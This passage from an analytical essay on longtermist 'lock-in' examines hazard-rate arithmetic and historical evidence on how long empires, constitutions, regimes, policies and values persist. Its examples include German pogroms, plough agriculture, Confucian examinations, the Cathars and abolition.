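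Tarsney replies that the good and bad periods would have to cancel almost exactly, which would be a strange coincidence. This is a good answer to the claim that the value would be zero, but the value could still be small. A civilisation that spent half its time at +10 units a year and half at −9 would average +0.5, a twentieth of what someone picturing only the good periods would expect. Few people have any idea whether a real civilisation's average would be positive or negative.

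For regimes, the worry is the more familiar one that the feature has been described too vaguely. "A world government exists" may have a very low hazard rate, while "a world government exists and its subjects can remove it" has a much higher one. Citing the first rate as evidence about the second repeats the mistake of the reformer who protected elections but not their honesty.

### How often a candidate is genuine

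Tarsney's suspicion about institutions led to a short debate on the EA Forum in April 2021 between Michael Aird and Jack Malde. Aird, posting as MichaelA (2021), wrote in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism (Tarsney, 2020)* that Tarsney's model had made him give slightly lower priority to risks such as the lock-in of a bad system of government. Malde asked whether lock-in implies persistence by definition. If it does, an argument that institutions tend not to persist can't make lock-in less important.

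Aird agreed about the definition and still thought that a true lock-in would matter just as much, but he now thought it less likely that a state that looked like lock-in really was one. He compared this to learning that a catastrophic pandemic was less probable than he had believed, though no less bad. Malde was still puzzled, because Tarsney hardly argues for the claim that institutions are less persistent than civilisation itself and seems to treat it as obvious.

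Malde was right that Tarsney offers little evidence for the claim, but part of it is true by logic alone, because a civilisation's good system of government can't outlast the civilisation itself. Logic doesn't settle how much longer the civilisation would last. If the institutions of a world government were nearly as durable as Greaves and MacAskill suggest they might be, the hazard rates for the system of government and for the civilisation could be almost equal.

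Aird also noted that if neither good nor bad systems of government last, it becomes harder to say why keeping civilisation in existence is so valuable, which brings back the worry about neutral attractors. He suggested one possible answer, that good outcomes might be easier to lock in than bad ones. This is a substantial claim about politics that the hazard arithmetic does not support.

The exchange leaves open how many of the states that look locked in actually are. Suppose an observer gives a regime a 1% chance of being locked in, with an annual hazard of one in ten million, and a 99% chance of being ordinary, with an annual hazard of 1%.

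| Years from now | Chance that the regime still exists | Observer's estimate of its yearly hazard if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.99% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.97% |
| 500 | 1.7% | 0.40% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.0045% |
| 1 million | 0.9% | 0.00001% |

The estimated hazard falls even though neither possible hazard ever changes. Tarsney notes the same effect in his model. When people are unsure about r, longer survival is evidence that r was low all along. Putting the average hazard into the survival formula is therefore a serious error. A constant hazard of 0.99% a year would make survival for a million years practically impossible, but the correct probability of surviving that long is 0.9%.

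In Tarsney's calculation, most of the expected value comes from the small chance that r is very low. He thinks people should assign at least a one-in-a-thousand chance to the settlement of other stars and, if that happens, at least a one-in-a-thousand chance to r being one in a million or less. Those two guesses alone make the pandemic research worth at least 47 times as much as the public health spending. He is uneasy about this result because it depends on tiny probabilities of astronomical value, and many philosophers doubt that such probabilities should decide what people do.

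Uncertainty about r raises a state's expected duration much more than it raises the chance that the state will last. The regime in the table has a 1% chance of being one that lasts ten million years on average, which gives it an expected duration of about 100,000 years. Yet it has only an even chance of surviving the next 70 years. It might deserve attention from someone choosing what to work on, but a forecaster who called it locked in would very probably be wrong.

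The regime's chance of lasting a million years is close to the chance that it was a genuine lock-in to begin with. If the observer raised the estimate that it was genuine from 1% to 10%, its chance of lasting that long would rise from 0.9% to 9%. Learning that ordinary regimes last 200 years on average instead of 100 would make no difference at that scale.

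## How long regimes and constitutions have lasted

Empires have lasted two or three centuries on average, and about half of all national constitutions have ended before their twentieth year. These figures imply roughly a 0.3% to 4% chance of ending each year, which is thousands of times too high for an even chance of lasting a million years. But a few cases may be much more durable than the average, and researchers disagree about whether regimes become more or less likely to end as they age.

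### Empires and states

Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found that the lifetimes of 41 ancient empires fit an exponential distribution, which a constant risk of collapse would produce. If the risk was constant, an empire that had stood for 200 years was as likely to fall in the next year as one that had stood for 20. The empires dated from between 3000 BC and AD 600 and lasted about 220 years on average.

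The earlier sample was small and stopped early, so Ciliberti's *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (2025) repeated the analysis with 168 empires from the last five thousand years. It counted any polity that ruled at least one other polity as an empire. The mean lifetime was 298 years and the median was 210, close to the 207 expected from an exponential distribution with that mean. A standard test found no significant departure from the exponential curve. Ciliberti notes that this does not prove the curve is right, and the test was also rather lenient because he had fitted the curve to the same data. He suggests that empires do not become safer with age because their rivals are adapting too.

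Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its formation and then levelled off. They proposed several possible causes, including environmental damage and growing inequality. Luke Kemp, a co-author, explained in a BBC article, reprinted in the Bangladesh Post as *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), that the pattern appeared in two databases, one with 324 states from between 2000 BC and AD 1800 and the other with 291 polities. It remained when the team left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived.

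After the second century, a state's risk of ending no longer rises with age, so some readers were wrong to infer that states have a "shelf life" of 200 years.

The rise in hazard over the first two centuries is harder to interpret. If states differed only in durability, the fragile ones would fall first and the hazard among the survivors would decline, so a rising hazard seems to show that individual states weaken as they age. But the same pattern would appear if historians had missed many states that ended early. For example, it would appear if every state had a constant yearly hazard of 0.5% and its chance of entering the database rose in proportion to its lifetime, reaching 100% for states that lasted at least 200 years.

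| Age of state | True yearly hazard | Yearly hazard among recorded states |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 100 years | 0.5% | 0.28% |
| 200 years or more | 0.5% | 0.5% |

In the example, the recorded states seem to face a rising risk of ending for two centuries and a constant risk after that, although no state's actual risk changes with age. One rule for the team's own database may have had a similar effect. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024) included only states whose institutions could work without relying on the ruler's charisma. A kingdom that fell apart when its founder died might fail that test, and the data would then be missing a short-lived state. Nobody knows how many such states are missing, so the constant risk after 200 years is better supported than the rise before it. Arbesman and Ciliberti also found a constant risk after 200 years.

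### What counts as an ending

The dates in these databases mark very different events. In Kemp's database, an ending can be the collapse of a whole society, a change of political form such as Rome's from republic to empire, or the replacement of one Chinese dynasty by another. CSER, the Cambridge research centre where Kemp built the database, also describes a stricter version, in which a state ends only when it loses its independence for more than 25 years.

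Choosing a different start or end date can greatly change where a state ranks by lifespan. The Byzantine Empire, counted from the founding of Constantinople in 330, lasted 1,123 years if it ended with the Ottoman conquest of 1453, but 874 if it ended when crusaders took the city in 1204. Kemp left out 30 polities because their dates were too uncertain or because they might not have been states. Two of them, Elam (in what is now Iran) and Venice, are among the five longest-lived empires in Ciliberti's data.

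Chinese history shows that estimates of how long regimes last depend on the unit measured. Haywood, in *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, reports that emperors' reigns ended at a constant rate for over two thousand years, with a half-life of 10 years. Kemp mentions a study of 22 dynasties from the same period whose lifetimes followed a power law, which implies that dynasties became less likely to end in any given year as they aged. Rule by emperors lasted from 221 BC to 1912.

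| What has to last | Record, 221 BC to 1912 | Rough yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|
| An emperor's reign | Half ended within 10 years | 6.9% |
| A dynasty | 22 in 2,132 years | 1% |
| Rule by emperors | One ending in 2,132 years | 0.05% |

The figure for dynasties assumes they were consecutive, although some overlapped. The highest of these hazards is about 150 times the lowest, and a forecaster asked whether "the Chinese regime" of AD 1000 would last could have defended using any of the three. The last figure is little better than a guess because it rests on a single ending.

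### National constitutions

Written constitutions have clearer dates. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, tried to record every constitution of every independent state from 1789 to 2006, except Britain's. They count a constitution as ended when it is replaced or formally suspended, but not when it is changed through its own amendment procedure, however large the change. Of 792 constitutional systems, 518 had been replaced, 82 had been suspended and 192 were still in force. They estimated that more than half of constitutions last less than 20 years.

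Regimes and constitutions can outlast each other. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions after 1844 under consistently authoritarian governments. Chile's 1980 constitution, which the dictator Augusto Pinochet commissioned, survived the return to democracy with heavy amendments. Only about half of all constitutional replacements came into force within three years of a regime change. So constitutions are short-lived partly because rulers often rewrite them, and their short lives exaggerate how often power changes hands.

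A constitution's yearly risk of dying first rises with age and then falls. I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) gives a passage from the same team's later book, in which the risk peaks at about 27 deaths per 1,000 constitutions a year at age 15 and falls to about 20 per 1,000 by age 50. These rates don't fit the estimate that half of constitutions die within two decades, because if the risk never exceeded 27 per 1,000, at least 58% would still be in force at age 20. The pattern of rising and then falling risk is therefore probably more reliable than the rates themselves.

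The fall after age 15 may occur because constitutions become more secure as people get used to them, or because the fragile ones end first. If half of all constitutions had a constant yearly hazard of 5% and the other half had one of 1%, the average hazard among the survivors would fall from 3% to 1.5% in 50 years without any constitution becoming safer.

Milan Svolik's *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation* (2008) uses a statistical model in which some democracies can be consolidated, with no remaining risk of returning to dictatorship, while others survive only because circumstances have been favorable. He found that economic development affects whether a democracy consolidates, but not how soon an unconsolidated one fails. The method separates durability from luck better than a simple average can. But zero risk for consolidated democracies is an assumption of the model,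 and a few decades of data could not distinguish it from a risk of 1 in 10,000.

*Cliophysics*, a statistical study of political stability in Africa, found that the failure rate in some countries was U-shaped, high for new polities and again for old ones, while other countries had different patterns. Because findings vary this much across studies and countries, no general rule about age can show whether a particular regime is becoming less likely to fail.

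Elkins and his co-authors trace most replacements to a leader who wants more power than the constitution allows. Such a leader can stay within the document, by amending it or getting a court to reinterpret it, or can discard it. Discarding is less attractive when other politicians would resist, or when amendment is easy. In their data, constitutions with flexible amendment procedures did last longer. Norway's, adopted in 1814, is a favourite example. In a paper for its bicentenary, covered in The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton credited its survival largely to how easy it is to change. They counted only 14 national constitutions out of 900 that had reached the age of 100. (That share understates how durable constitutions are, since most of the 900 were less than a century old at the time or would have been.)

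If constitutions last because they are easy to change, a constitution's age is weak evidence that anything in it is fixed. A country could amend every article in turn without replacing its constitution.

### Clauses that nobody may amend

Some drafters have tried to protect particular rules by forbidding amendments to them. Yaniv Roznai found in *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017) that about a sixth of the constitutions adopted before 1945 had such clauses, compared with more than half of those adopted since 1989.

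A constitution can forbid amendment of one of its clauses, but a determined opponent can still replace the whole document. Greece's 1952 constitution made the country's status as a "crowned democracy" unamendable. After a military dictatorship fell in 1974, about 69% of voters chose a republic, and the 1975 constitution made the republican form of government unamendable instead. France banned any proposal to abolish its republican form of government in 1884. In July 1940, after defeat by Germany, its parliament voted 569 to 80 to let Marshal Pétain draw up a new constitution, and he ruled a "French State" until 1944. The ban returned in 1946 and is also in the present constitution.

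President Mamadou Tandja of Niger had reached a two-term limit that could not be amended, so he replaced the constitution by referendum in 2009. The army overthrew him six months later.

Other unamendable clauses have failed while the constitution around them survived. Portugal's 1976 constitution put collective ownership of the main means of production on a list of principles that amendments had to respect, but parliament amended the list in 1989. Honduras had an unamendable ban on presidents serving again, but in 2015 its Supreme Court declared the ban inapplicable, and the sitting president ran again and won.

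Germany's ban on amendments that would abolish democracy, federalism or the protection of human dignity has been in force since 1949. It has not yet faced a majority determined to remove it, so its survival is only weak evidence that it would withstand one. Such clauses may still help by giving judges a reason to stop a gradual erosion of democracy and by making it harder for a leader to claim that a takeover is an ordinary reform. But they protect a rule only against amendment. If a country's constitution has a 3% chance of being replaced each year, even a perfectly unamendable clause has a half-life of about 23 years unless the next constitution repeats it.

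### Dictatorships and revolutions

Many datasets record only whether a country is democratic, which makes it hard to tell whether a dictatorship has survived the loss of its leader or given way to another dictatorship. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz instead tracked the group in power. They counted a regime as continuing if someone from the leadership group replaced a fallen dictator, and as ending if a different group took over, whether or not elections followed. They identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, and about half of all regime changes were from one autocracy to another.

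A dataset of democracies and dictatorships would record four unrelated juntas in a row in one country as a single long dictatorship. That is the right way to count for the lock-in claim "this country will not be free", but not for the claim "these rulers cannot be removed". Geddes had found in 1999 that the kind of autocracy also makes a large difference to how long it lasts. Military regimes lasted about nine years on average, and single-party regimes about 23.

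Some of the most durable autocracies began in violent revolution. In *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue that radical governments provoke wars with domestic and foreign enemies, and that those that survive emerge stronger because the wars give the new elite a reason to stay united, produce an army loyal to the ruling party, and destroy rival centres of power such as churches and landowners. In a 2020 statistical study of autocracies from 1900 to 2015, Levitsky, Way and two colleagues found that those that began in revolution lasted unusually long. The Soviet regime survived for 74 years, through famine and a German invasion, and the Chinese one has been in power since 1949.

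The same wars destroy some revolutionary regimes early. Hungary's Soviet republic lasted 133 days in 1919, and Vietnam's army drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia after less than four years. Levitsky and Way discuss both, so their cases include failures. But they count a regime as revolutionary only if it made a serious effort to transform society, and rebels who lost power within weeks would hardly have had time to make one. Leaving those rebels out would make revolutionary regimes look somewhat more durable than they are.

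They also think that the advantage fades when the founding generation dies. If so, a revolutionary regime's risk of collapse is high while it fights for survival, low for several decades, and then higher again. An estimate of that risk from the middle period alone would be far too low. Revolutionary regimes are also few, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a revolution from the effects of the countries and decades in which revolutions happened.

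### Policies that barely passed or failed

These datasets measure how long something lasted, but not how long it made a difference, which depends on what would have happened without it. *Persistence in Policy* (Zach Freitas-Groff, 2023) studies this for ordinary policies, using more than 800 state policies that were the subject of close referendums in the United States since 1900. Chance largely determines whether a measure gets 50.5% or 49.5% of the vote, so the measures that barely failed show roughly what would have happened to those that barely passed if they had failed too.

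When a measure narrowly passed, the policy was over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later than if the measure had failed. Freitas-Groff argues that this happens mainly because people stop paying attention to an issue after the vote. Voters can therefore live for decades with a policy they would no longer choose, or without one they would now choose.

This is the best evidence in the literature that a contingent political choice can matter a century later, because the study was designed to compare the alternatives. It measures something close to Tarsney's r, the rate at which the difference between two alternatives disappears. If the gap starts at 100 percentage points and is 40 after a century, it shrinks by an average of 0.9% a year. At that rate, only a hundredth of a point would be left after 1,000 years. But the gap seems to shrink early and then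 stay fairly steady, so a constant rate fits badly, and there are no older referendums to check a longer forecast against. Measures with close votes may also be unusual. A measure that lost despite having overwhelming support in most years would probably have passed soon afterwards.

### What long survival can prove

Suppose a regime is picked for study at its founding and then lasts 1,000 years without a break. If its yearly hazard is r, the chance of its lasting that long is e^(−1,000r), which falls to 5% when r is about 0.3%. This is the 95% upper bound on the hazard, because at any higher hazard the regime would have had less than a 5% chance of lasting 1,000 years. At a hazard of 0.3%, it would have only a 5% chance of lasting another 1,000 years.

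As a rule of thumb, the upper bound on a regime's yearly risk of failure is 3 divided by the number of regime-years observed without a failure. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million failure-free regime-years. Ciliberti's 168 empires lasted about 50,000 years in total. Even if none of them had fallen and all had faced the same yearly risk, the bound would be only about 1 in 17,000. With 200 regimes in the world, collecting three million regime-years would take 15,000 years without a failure.

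The hazard could be far below the 0.3% bound, because a regime that could last a billion years would also be expected to survive its first 1,000. Estimating how likely it is that a regime is that durable requires starting with a prior probability, an estimate made before looking at the regime's survival, and updating it by Bayes' rule.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 prior probability that a regime is durable, with a yearly hazard of one in a million, and that otherwise it is ordinary, with a yearly hazard of 1%. A durable regime almost certainly survives 500 years, while an ordinary one has a 0.67% chance. Because survival is about 148 times as likely for a durable regime, lasting 500 years raises the odds that the regime is durable from 1:999 to about 148:999, or a probability of 13%. The last column repeats the calculation with an ordinary hazard of 0.3%, close to the average for Ciliberti's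 empires.

| Years survived | Chance that the regime is durable, if ordinary hazard is 1% | If ordinary hazard is 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 13% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 2% |
| 2,000 | Over 99.9% | 29% |

A disagreement about ordinary regimes changes the 1,000-year probability from near certainty to 2%, and both hazard rates are realistic for some kind of regime.

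The 96% figure also depends on allowing only two possible hazards, 1% and one in a million. If we add a hazard of 1 in 10,000, with a prior probability of 1 in 100, the probability of the one-in-a-million hazard falls from 96% to about 10%, and most of the rest goes to the new hazard. This is because a regime with a hazard of 1 in 10,000 would have a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 years. Surviving that long is therefore good evidence against a 1% hazard, but it barely helps distinguish 1 in 10,000 from one in a million.

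All of this assumes that nobody chose the regime because it had lasted, but people notice old regimes for exactly that reason, which creates survivorship bias. If 168 empires had the same constant hazard, with an average lifetime of 298 years, we would expect about six to pass 1,000 years by luck. Ciliberti's five longest-lived empires all did. Luck can therefore explain a millennium of survival among the longest-lived of a large group of empires, and the 0.3% bound doesn't apply to a regime chosen afterwards for its longevity. Two of the five, Elam and the Pandyan dynasty of south India, lasted about 2,000 years, which is harder to attribute to luck because we would expect only 0.2 empires to last that long. Doubtful claims of continuity also matter most for records this long.

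A more generous rule predicts how long a regime will last from its age. *Theories and Models*, a chapter on predicting societal collapse, describes the writer Nassim Taleb's idea that the longer human institutions have survived, the longer we should expect them to last. The astrophysicist J. R. Gott made a similar argument by assuming that we are observing something at a random moment in its life. On this assumption, a regime that is 1,000 years old has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 years and about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. This is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows only the regime's age. But we also have data on empires, and if Arbesman and Ciliberti are right that the hazard is constant and similar for all empires, an empire's age does not help predict how much longer it will last.

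The record also comes from conditions that may not continue. Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) shows that about half of the countries that existed in 1816 no longer do, but that few have disappeared since 1945. At premodern rates, there would have been far more conquests since then. Regimes kept falling at a high rate over roughly the same period, as the 280 autocracies show. Someone extrapolating from either rate in 1940 could not have known which would change.

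Future hazards could also differ in kind from past ones. Nuclear weapons could end many governments on the same day, a risk that no ancient empire faced and that even a perfect estimate of premodern hazards would miss. The hazard could also be lower for a world government, because it would have no rivals. Every empire in these datasets had them, and Ciliberti's explanation for the constant hazard depends on competition between them. But no world government has ever existed, so there is no direct record of how long one would last. Data on empires can still show which causes of collapse it would need to escape, but an estimate that its hazard is one in a million would have to come from an argument about how it would work.

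## How values have lasted and how they have changed

The end of a belief is usually harder to date than the fall of an empire, so researchers who study how beliefs persist mostly compare places. They check whether towns or countries that differed long ago still differ in the same way. Such lasting differences don't necessarily mean that a value itself has lasted.

### Values, differences and origins

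Suppose that 90% of people in one village and 60% in another once believed that wives should obey their husbands. The table shows how the two villages might look centuries later.

| Share who believe it now | Has the value lasted? | Has the difference lasted? |
|---|---|---|
| 75% in both villages | Yes | No |
| 40% and 10% | Mostly not | Yes |
| 90% and 60% | Yes | Yes |

A claim about how a difference began goes further than a claim that it has lasted. Suppose the stricter village burned a woman as a witch in 1600, and the gap of 30 percentage points remains. The burning may have made the village stricter, or the village may have burned her because it was already strict. In the second case, the burning predicts the present difference but does not explain it.

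The duration definition of lock-in is about whether a value lasts, while MacAskill's persistent path-dependence requires that an event that could have gone differently still matters. Most of the statistical research is closer to MacAskill's concept. Broadstreet's *The Persistence of Historical Persistence* defines its subject as causal effects that operate over a decade or more and explain variation between places. Researchers can find strong persistence of this kind in a country where almost everyone's values have changed.

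### Pogroms and ploughs

Most studies of cultural persistence follow the same steps, according to Sevilla's *Persistence a critical review* (2023). The researchers find a correlation between a historical measure and a modern one, argue that the historical event caused the modern outcome, and then argue that culture transmitted the effect.

The best-known example comes from Germany, where, during the Black Death, people in many towns accused Jews of poisoning the wells and murdered them, while other towns left their Jewish communities alone. Voigtländer and Voth (2012), in *Persecution Perpetuated*, compared more than 300 towns to see whether those with a pogrom around 1349 were more antisemitic in the 1920s and 1930s. They used six measures, including votes for the Nazis, letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*, deportations, and attacks on synagogues in November 1938. Their regressions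 controlled for each town's population and religious make-up.

In 1938, people damaged or destroyed synagogues in 94% of the towns with a medieval pogrom and 79% of those without one. In 1928, when the Nazis won only 2.6% of the vote nationally, their share was also about 1.4 percentage points higher in the towns with a medieval pogrom.

These effects are large for something so old, but the medieval pogroms account for less than 5% of the variation between towns in whether synagogues were attacked. The national government was encouraging the attacks, so they took place in 90% of the towns. A difference between towns may have lasted since 1349, but the government of the day mattered far more in most of them.

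A difference in attitudes is hard to sustain for almost 600 years, or about 23 generations. If each generation keeps 97% of the difference, half of it remains at the end. If each keeps 90%, only 9% remains, and if each keeps half, one part in eight million remains. Parents alone are unlikely to pass on their attitudes reliably enough, so a child's neighbours, priests and teachers would have to pass on much the same ones.

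This is more plausible in small towns with few newcomers. The median town in the study had no more than 9,000 inhabitants even in 1933, and Voigtländer and Voth attribute part of the persistence to low mobility. The link was much weaker in the northern trading cities of the Hanseatic League, in southern cities that were more open to trade, and in towns that grew quickly after 1750. However, geographical isolation made no direct difference, which fits poorly with this explanation.

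Voigtländer and Voth also examined surveys from the 1990s and 2000s that asked, for example, whether Jews were responsible for their own persecution. In *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (2015), they reported that Germans who grew up under the Nazis were much more antisemitic than those born earlier or later. Twelve years of schooling and propaganda influenced that generation for life, but later generations did not inherit the full effect.

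Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than working with a hoe and is harder to combine with child care. The economist Ester Boserup suggested that men therefore did most of the field work in plough societies, and that people there came to think women belonged at home. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn tested this idea in *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013) by linking records of how ethnic groups traditionally farmed to modern surveys and employment figures. They found that women's labour force participation was roughly 15 percentage points lower in countries with a plough tradition than in otherwise similar countries without one.

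People who already favoured male authority may have been quicker to adopt the plough, so Alesina and colleagues looked at which crops the land suited. Wheat, barley and rye benefit much more from ploughing than sorghum and millet do, and the land's suitability for each group of crops predicted both plough use and modern attitudes. They also studied the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States, who shared a country's laws and labour market but had different ancestries. Those whose ancestors came from plough-using societies were still less supportive of gender equality, which suggests that families passed on part of the effect.

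Here too, the difference between groups lasted better than the value itself. The labour force participation rate of American women rose from about 34% in 1950 to about 60% in 2000, a larger change than the whole gap that the study associates with the plough.

### Could neighbouring places explain the results?

Places near each other tend to be alike. If two unrelated things both happen to be more common in the south of a country than in the north, data from hundreds of towns will seem to confirm a link between them. But because nearby towns are alike, they count as fewer independent pieces of evidence, and in the extreme case as only two, one for the south and one for the north.

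The economist Morgan Kelly raised this objection against 27 studies in 2019, showing in the original version of *The Standard Errors of Persistence* that the problem could make chance patterns look overwhelmingly significant. Conley and Kelly (2024) developed the argument in a paper with the same title. They scattered 250 imaginary towns across a square and gave each town two unrelated numbers that varied gradually across the map. They then calculated the t-statistic, an estimated effect divided by its standard error. With independent data, chance produces a value beyond 2 in either direction about 5% of the time. In their simulations this happened 38% of the time, and 8% of the values were beyond 4.

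They then took one leading regression from each of 30 published studies, added controls for gradual changes across the map, and grouped locations into a few large blocks instead of treating them as many separate points. Only two of the 30 effects remained significant at the 5% level. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no effect, was 0.07 for the pogroms and 0.18 for the plough.

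The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. With four blocks, the usual number, a t-statistic has to reach 3.2 to be significant at the 5% level. A real effect three standard errors from zero would fail that test nearly half the time. Conley and Kelly therefore don't claim to have disproved any study. They write that the legacies of history could be overwhelming or trivial, and that the data can't show which.

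The evidence from immigrants' children only partly avoids the problem. It rules out differences between the places where people now live as an explanation, but their ancestors' countries were still neighbours.

Supporters of persistence research accept that the danger is real. *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis* (Becker, Boll and Voth, 2026) presents software to detect and correct an extreme form of it. But in *Persistence*, a survey of the field, Voth questions the critiques and concludes that persistence is real and that researchers should now study when it breaks down. The two sides disagree about how many published findings would hold up after a fair correction.

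### The dispute over the German data

In a separate criticism of the pogrom study, the historians Guinnane and Hoffman (2025), in *Persistence and Historical Evidence*, found that a few unusual towns produced its result for the 1928 Nazi vote. Of the 16 towns that fitted the regression worst, 14 were in Bavaria. When they used a method that gives less weight to unusual towns, the estimated effect fell from 1.4 percentage points to 0.3. They think lasting regional differences in politics and religion are a more promising explanation.

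In their *Reply to Guinnane and Hoffman*, Voigtländer and Voth accused the critics of searching for specifications in which statistical significance disappears, and repeated their own analysis without Bavaria. The table gives four of their six results in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Outcome | Effect of a medieval pogrom, all towns | Effect without Bavaria |
|---|---|---|
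| Attack on Jews in the 1920s | 6.1 (2.3) | 4.6 (2.9) |
| Far-right vote, 1924 | 1.5 (1.1) | 1.3 (0.7) |
| Nazi vote, 1928 | 1.4 (0.6) | 0.7 (0.4) |
| Synagogue damaged or destroyed, 1938 | 12.4 (5.2) | 13.5 (5.9) |

They call the two sets of results nearly identical. That is fair for the synagogue attacks, but the effect on the Nazi vote is only half as large without Bavaria. Guinnane and Hoffman treat the finding on synagogue attacks as the only statistically robust one, although they dispute what it means.

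The argument has since moved to the medieval sources. In *Persistence Perpetuated, Response to Joseph Francis*, Voigtländer and Voth (2026) answered a critic who had used large language models to recode which towns had pogroms. They reported that the new coding changed about 8% of the entries, contained many linguistic and historical mistakes, and overturned none of their conclusions. They also stressed that comparisons between nearby towns still showed highly significant persistence. This is also their best answer to Kelly's objection, because nearby towns differ little in characteristics that vary gradually across the map.

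The synagogue result makes some lasting link likely, but the size of the link is uncertain, and pogroms were not randomly distributed across towns. Freitas-Groff's study of close referendums is stronger evidence of causation, although it covers policies instead of values. Typical effects in this literature are small. An abridged version of Sevilla's review, *Persistence*, pooled estimates from several studies and found an effect of about 0.11 standard deviations of the modern outcome for each standard deviation of the historical cause. On its own, a cause of that strength accounts for about 1% of the variation in the modern outcome.

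### Confucianism and official careers

The history of particular value systems shows more clearly than statistical studies what people did to keep a value alive. China in the fifth to third centuries BC had so many rival traditions that later writers called the period the Hundred Schools. Confucians emphasised duties within the family and the state, Mohists argued for equal concern for everyone, and Legalists wanted strict laws and punishments. The Qin rulers, who unified China in 221 BC, favoured Legalism. In 213 BC they ordered the burning of privately owned copies of classics that Confucians revered.

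Under the next dynasty, the Han, Emperor Wu reserved official teaching posts for experts in the Confucian classics in 136 BC, and in 124 BC he founded an academy to train officials in them. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill presents Confucianism's victory as a case of one value system becoming entrenched after a period of open competition. But Confucianism did not win immediately. Liang Cai, in *Witchcraft and the Rise of the First Confucian Empire* (2014), identified only six Confucians among 77 leading officials of Wu's reign. After the Han dynasty fell in AD 220, Buddhism and Daoism also won large followings.

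Competitive examinations for government posts later gave Confucianism a stronger hold. In 1313 the Mongol court made the commentaries of the philosopher Zhu Xi the standard for candidates, although an earlier court had banned his teaching. Families who wanted a son in office had to have him memorise the approved texts, whatever they thought of them. The men who passed went on to set and mark the examinations, so the system was self-reinforcing in Greif and Laitin's terms.

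China's Neo-Confucian examination curriculum lasted, with interruptions, for almost six centuries. After a series of military defeats, the Qing government abolished the examinations in 1905 to push students into modern schools. The new republic removed the classics from primary schools in 1912. Confucianism lost most of its official standing within those seven years, although many families went on teaching respect for parents and for learning. The Communist Party ran a mass campaign against Confucius in the 1970s, but since 2004 it has named its language institutes abroad after him.

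The examinations also preserved a somewhat different Confucianism from the one the Han had adopted, because Zhu Xi had reinterpreted the classics and changed which of them mattered most. Hanson observes more generally on Overcoming Bias that cities, firms and nations can last almost indefinitely while their values change a great deal.

### The suppression of Catharism

The Cathars of southern France rejected the Catholic Church and believed that an evil power had made the material world. Pope Innocent III called a crusade against them in 1208, and the next year his army massacred the people of Béziers. Twenty years of war put the region under rulers who would cooperate with the Church, but Catharism survived.

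From the 1230s, inquisitors carried out most of the remaining suppression of the Cathars. They questioned whole villages, wrote down the answers and compared them. In 1245 and 1246 they interviewed more than 5,000 people around Toulouse. The Cathars were especially vulnerable because only full members could perform the rite that made a believer a full member, so each one the authorities caught made it harder to create new ones. The last known full member in the region died at the stake in 1321, more than a century after the crusade began.

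R. I. Moore argued in *The War on Heresy* (2012) that the organised Cathar church was largely an invention of its persecutors, but other medievalists strongly disagree. If Moore is right, the inquisitors had much less to destroy, and the case is weaker evidence that force can eliminate a well-organised value system. Force can end a value system, but suppressing the Cathars took an army and several generations of inquisitors. The Waldensians, whom the Church also condemned in the twelfth century, survived persecution in remote Alpine valleys and still have churches today.

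### Was the abolition of slavery bound to happen?

Slavery had existed in most large societies for thousands of years when a campaign against the slave trade began in Britain in 1787. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free most of the enslaved people in its colonies. In 1888 Brazil became the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery, and Mauritania abolished it in 1981.

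Christopher Leslie Brown argued in *Moral Capital* (2006) that the British campaign against the slave trade could easily not have happened. Many Britons had thought slavery wrong for decades without doing anything about it. In Brown's account, the loss of the American colonies led them to argue about their nation's moral character, and opposing the trade became a way to demonstrate virtue. MacAskill relies heavily on this work in *What We Owe the Future*, and thinks slavery might still be widespread and legal today if history had gone differently.

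Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery for economic reasons, as its Caribbean colonies became less valuable. Later research has weakened the simple version of this explanation. Seymour Drescher showed in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still growing when Parliament banned the trade. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimated that Britain's campaign to suppress the trade cost it nearly 2% of national income a year for sixty years.

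Other broad causes could have led to abolition even if it was not profitable. Enslaved people in Haiti won their freedom by revolt in the 1790s, and a huge uprising in Jamaica began less than two years before Parliament voted to abolish slavery in 1833. Newspapers and voluntary societies made mass politics possible, and about 390,000 Britons signed petitions against the slave trade in 1792. Vermont, Pennsylvania and Denmark all acted against slavery or the slave trade between 1777 and 1792, which suggests a shared cause. But these cases were not independent, because Quakers and other reformers on both sides of the Atlantic read one another's work and encouraged one another.

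Abolition could also be reversed. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, restored it in 1802 and did not abolish it again until 1848. Industry did not make forced labour obsolete either, as Nazi Germany's use of millions of forced labourers shows.

There is good evidence that the timing and route of abolition were contingent, but much weaker evidence that slavery would still be legal today without the British campaign. In Tarsney's terms, if abolition would otherwise have come sixty years later, the campaign made a difference for sixty years, which still matters enormously to the people who would have lived in slavery. The long delay between the moral arguments against slavery and the campaign also gives some support to Hanson, who doubts on Overcoming Bias that expert deliberation has done much to change values.

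### Footbinding and the cost of acting alone

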